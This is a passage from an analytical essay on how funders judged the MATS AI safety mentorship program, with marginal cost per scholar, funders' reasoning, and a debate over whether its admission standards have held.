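Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety sooner, even if some would eventually have entered the field without it. By that standard, the better evidence in the 2024 survey is that 10% of alumni said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. These are also alumni's own guesses, but they could be tested by comparing how long alumni and narrowly rejected applicants took to find a first job.

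Kidd opposed admitting people by lottery, partly because mentors volunteer their time and insist on choosing whom they work with. Thomas-Walters answered that the near-miss study would not require a lottery or make any cohort worse. Kidd said that an updated impact analysis was under way, and that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact but never shared them.

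## How other funders judged the program

Other funders have given MATS far less than Open Philanthropy, but some published more of their reasons. Their largest known contributions come to about $2.4 million, compared with roughly $42 million that Open Philanthropy has awarded or promised since the pilot. Those who gave reasons mostly thought MATS was good at what it does, but they disagreed about whether the field needed more newcomers and what kind of researcher MATS was producing.

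### The Long-Term Future Fund's case for MATS

In June 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) granted $316,000 for the program, which then lasted eight weeks and had seven mentors. That February, the fund had given Oliver Zhang $3,600 to run a mentorship program with Evan Hubinger, which was apparently the pilot.

Caleb Parikh, one of the fund's managers, explained the larger grant in 2023. Parikh wrote that when MATS began, junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment research, and many of those were informal, some starting with a cold email or a meeting at a conference. MATS had since attracted many more qualified applicants than it had places for, and the vast majority of participants reported a good experience. Parikh also believed that MATS had substantially increased the number of mentored positions. This is the most important point in the case for the grant, because mentor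 time was the main constraint. A researcher who would never run an internship alone may take several scholars if someone else handles applications and housing.

Parikh was puzzled that research organizations did not run larger internship programs, and guessed that MATS did it better than an organization trying for the first time would. The drawback of MATS was that its scholars had fewer routes into a job with a manager than interns, who can move into one at the same organization. Many scholars had instead continued with their mentors or received LTFF grants for independent projects.

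The LTFF therefore also funded work that scholars did after MATS. It gave $167,480 to a four-person team to continue a MATS project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems. Thomas Larsen, who assessed that application, thought the team's output at MATS was reasonable but expected the approach to improve monitoring slightly at most. Strong references, including one from a MATS mentor, made him more enthusiastic. The fund also approved $195,000 for Leap Laboratories, a new interpretability organization, mainly because of research its founder, Jessica Rumbelow, had done at MATS. Together the two grants exceeded the fund's grant to MATS. Outside assessors thus found some scholars' work worth funding, and the program's own budget leaves out much of the cost of turning a scholar into a working researcher.

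The LTFF was only partly independent of Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal, who first evaluated the MATS grant, chaired the fund while working at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. If that share applied to every grant, Open Philanthropy supplied about $142,000 of the $316,000 MATS grant and about 87% of the two funders' combined support for the second cohort. Bergal wrote that the views in the fund's report were personal and that an LTFF grant did not make one from Open Philanthropy more likely. But Open Philanthropy had recommended money for the same cohort two months earlier, so Bergal may well have known its view.

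Parikh's explanation is more independent, but Parikh wrote it a year later, when MATS had 15 mentors and a reputation, so it may not match what persuaded Bergal in 2022. Approval alone was only moderate praise, since the fund accepted half of the applications it considered in full between January 2022 and April 2023.

### What one more scholar costs

MATS has raised about $290,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects and explain their choices in public. Tristan Hume, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that the people he met on visits to MATS had impressed him. He gave the example of Marius Hobbhahn, whose interpretability research at MATS had helped inform the strategy of Anthropic's interpretability team. Hume was well placed to know whether the research was useful, but Anthropic hires MATS alumni, so it benefits when there are more of them.

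Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, had a closer tie to MATS as one of its mentors. He wrote that he had mentored many more people than he would have on his own. This directly supports Parikh's belief about mentoring positions, though it comes from one enthusiastic mentor. Nanda gave only a token sum through EA Community Choice, a 2024 funding round on Manifund that favored projects with many small donors, because he thought MATS was too large a funding opportunity for the round.

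In its appeal, MATS estimated that each scholar cost about $35,000, not counting staff time. Ryan Kidd later reported that donations had paid for 8.5 extra scholars in winter 2023–24 at $22,400 each, or $190,400 in all. At $35,000 each, the same money would have paid for 5.4 scholars.

Some costs, such as staff salaries and seminars, hardly change when a cohort grows by a few people. Others, such as stipends, housing and food, rise with every scholar. If the first kind total F and the second kind come to v per scholar, a cohort of n scholars costs F + vn. The average cost per scholar is F/n + v, but once the program is going ahead, the marginal cost of one more scholar is only v, at least until the office is full or MATS has to hire.

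The $35,000 estimate falls in between because it leaves out staff time but may include a share of rent and events. A lower stipend probably also explains part of the gap. That winter's cut in the hourly rate lowered the stipend for ten weeks of full-time work by $4,000 per scholar, to $12,000, which would be more than half of the $22,400.

The marginal cost later rose. MATS quoted $24,400 per extra scholar for summer 2024, and Kidd asked for $35,000 for summer 2025. MATS may have run out of spare room, or it may have budgeted cautiously and later spent less. A shortage of willing mentors is a less likely cause, since 78 people applied to mentor in winter 2024–25, though MATS did not want all of them.

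Dividing an Open Philanthropy grant by the number of scholars in a cohort gives neither the average nor the marginal cost per scholar. Open Philanthropy's grant to BERI was about $7,100 per scholar for the fourth cohort and about $41,900 for the fifth, although the two cohorts were nearly the same size. Including the money that went through AI Safety Support raises the figures to $27,800 and $53,600. These figures still leave out money from other funders, and MATS may have spent some of the grant money on extensions or kept it for later. The figures aren't marginal costs either, because the grants probably helped pay for staff and offices that MATS needed anyway.

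The marginal cost is the relevant figure for a small donor only if the donation adds a scholar. If Open Philanthropy would have covered the shortfall anyway, the donors saved it $190,400 and did not change the size of the cohort. MATS said it expected less money than its ideal program needed, so the donations probably made the cohort somewhat larger.

### Strong support from a few recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, its main donor, on grants. It asks a panel of "recommenders" to estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organization. The funder decides how much weight to give each recommender, and software turns the estimates into suggested amounts, which the funder can adjust. SFF also makes "Speculation Grants" to some applicants before the panel finishes.

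MATS received $885,000 this way in 2023, through BERI. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF, 2023), its panel later recommended $48,000, and Lightspeed Grants, a parallel program that Tallinn also funded, recommended $297,818. Under SFF's rules the early grant replaced both, so MATS received nothing beyond the $885,000. The two recommendations totaled 39% of what MATS had already been promised, and SFF did not explain the difference. SFF also did not say which cohort the money was for. If MATS spent the whole grant on the fourth cohort, that cohort's known funding would rise from $27,800 to about $42,600 per scholar, which would make up for much of the dip in Open Philanthropy's support.

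The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $639,000 for MATS, one of the largest grants of that round. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $289,000. SFF also recommended more money overall in 2025, so MATS's share of the total fell from 3.4% to 0.8%. SFF published no reasons for either amount. Open Philanthropy's $23.6 million commitment in May 2025 may have made MATS seem less in need.

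SFF also published what it would have recommended with a larger budget, which is a better guide to how its recommenders valued an additional dollar. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) lists $220,000 for MATS out of an extra $5 million, or 4.4%. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists $90,000 out of the same amount, or 1.8%. The recommenders still wanted to give MATS more, but it was a lower priority than in 2024.

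In both years, the whole MATS grant came from the six recommenders on SFF's Main Track. The two smaller panels, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track, gave MATS nothing, and neither did the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated recommender that averages everyone's estimates. SFF says its process favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the results do not represent the panel's average opinion. The grants therefore show that at least one Main Track recommender rated MATS highly each year, but SFF did not reveal who.

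Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, sat on the Freedom Track in both rounds and combined his findings in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025). He wrote that MATS was "by all accounts very good at what they do" and that its recruits were outstanding. He gave MATS a "medium" confidence rating and thought it could probably make good use of more than $2 million. He wrote that donors should "absolutely fund them", but only if their priority was supporting people starting out in alignment research.

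The program was not a priority for Mowshowitz himself. He doubted that a lack of talent was holding the field back, except in leadership and management, because so many good organizations were already short of money. He also worried that training programs might supply AI companies with people who make models more capable. He was less skeptical than in 2024, partly because AI companies seemed likely to hire every strong safety candidate they could find. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might also soon have much more money to donate, which would make it easier to support more researchers.

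Mowshowitz had given training programs low priority in the 2025 round because he expected other recommenders to favor them. The Freedom Track's zero is therefore weak evidence against MATS. His praise is also limited evidence in its favor, since he relied partly on other people's accounts and warned that he had no time to investigate every promising applicant seriously.

### Jobs, deference and what employers want

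Mowshowitz's doubt resembles an older worry about "mass movement building", that programs like MATS were bringing people into AI safety faster than the field could employ them. Kidd defended the program in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023), and MATS gave its main answers in the Manifund appeal. MATS said there that some alumni had founded organizations that hired other people, and that it expected more employers and funders to enter the field. It also counted alumni who returned to universities or industry as successes if they did more alignment-relevant work there or gained skills for a later safety job.

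The first answer is the strongest, because Apollo Research and the other organizations that alumni founded employ researchers. The last answer makes the program's success harder to test, since almost any technical job could build useful skills. Most alumni who replied to MATS's surveys were working in the field, which is evidence against the worst version of the worry.

By late 2025 Kidd considered the shortage of organizations a problem in itself. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he wrote that mentor applications were growing 2.2-fold a year and fellow applications 1.8-fold, and argued that the field needed more founders to make use of this talent. He acknowledged a conflict of interest as the founder of such an organization. MATS's new track for founders is consistent with his argument.

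Another worry is that scholars will adopt their mentors' assumptions without examining them. MATS replied that scholars spend far more time with one another than with their mentors. It houses people from different research groups together and invites speakers who disagree. A month into the in-person program, each scholar must submit a plan that names the danger the project addresses and explains how the research would reduce it. Several scholars had changed mentors when their interests diverged. These are sensible precautions, but MATS has not published a test of whether they make scholars more independent.

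In a 2024 online discussion, a critic who otherwise thought MATS was great argued that it should not just train the people existing safety teams want to hire. If the field had 10,000 researchers in interpretability and ten in theoretical work on the nature of agents, interpretability would have most of the jobs, money and concrete project ideas, so a program that followed demand would train still more interpretability researchers. The imbalance would grow even if the field had chosen badly at the start. The critic wanted MATS to use its standing with funders to argue for neglected research.

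Kidd answered that MATS was reviewing its priorities, and meanwhile invited proposals for projects that he might fund himself. He has been a Manifund "regrantor" since 2023, with a budget to give to projects of his choice. His offer was a personal response to a criticism of the organization, and it made him a potential funder on the site where MATS was raising money. The critic's argument is hard to dismiss, because a MATS team member had said a year earlier that funders' preferences partly determined the choice of mentors. But a program that ignored employers would worsen the shortage of jobs, so MATS cannot fully answer both objections.

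### Whether standards have held

Oliver Habryka made the sharpest criticism in reply to Kidd's essay on founders. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates the LessWrong forum, and was an LTFF manager when the fund published its reasons for supporting MATS. Lightcone also applies to SFF, so he and Kidd sometimes seek money from the same donor.

Kidd had argued that if outreach drew many weak candidates into AI safety, later programs such as MATS could keep their standards high. Habryka thought this would fail because people who feel the field owes them a place would learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, and some would press for lower standards. References, test scores and applications would become less reliable. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to relax admissions and inflate grades.

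Kidd replied that MATS's standards had risen with every program and that he felt little pressure from rejected applicants. MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, when it accepted about 7% of the applicants who completed every stage. Habryka answered that he would expect the rate to fall if his argument was right. If a program admits 33 of 100 applicants and 1,000 weaker people then apply too, the rate drops to 3% even if the same 33 get in.

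Kidd's better evidence was that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding-test scores had all improved. The coding scores are weak evidence because a later MATS review found that they did not predict mentors' ratings. Habryka suspected that the ratings had risen because more mentors now wanted machine-learning skill above all, and asked whether Kidd had figures for individual mentors over time. Kidd had no charts ready. He agreed that more mentors now cared mainly about how well scholars carried out research, and thought this was a good thing.

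The two were therefore partly measuring different qualities. Habryka wanted people who understand why AI might threaten humanity and can judge which research matters, and he claimed that by the end of a recent program half the scholars could not explain the danger. Kidd said this did not match his experience, though he acknowledged that the program's strategy workshops had drawn little interest. Someone who had been in the fourth and eighth cohorts thought quality had slipped slightly, and had met a few people in the eighth who seemed never to have considered the danger. But most of the eighth cohort were very concerned about it, and the fourth had included more people who were plainly incompetent.

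That is one person's memory of two cohorts, but it suggests that Habryka exaggerated a real change. As MATS grew, it probably became better at excluding weak researchers, while a smaller share of its scholars had spent years thinking about AI risk. A mentor in the same discussion found most projects at a recent poster session rather shallow, and blamed scholars' need for something to show employers after three months, even when the mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. Kidd expected strategic judgment to become more valuable as AI took over more of the experimental work.
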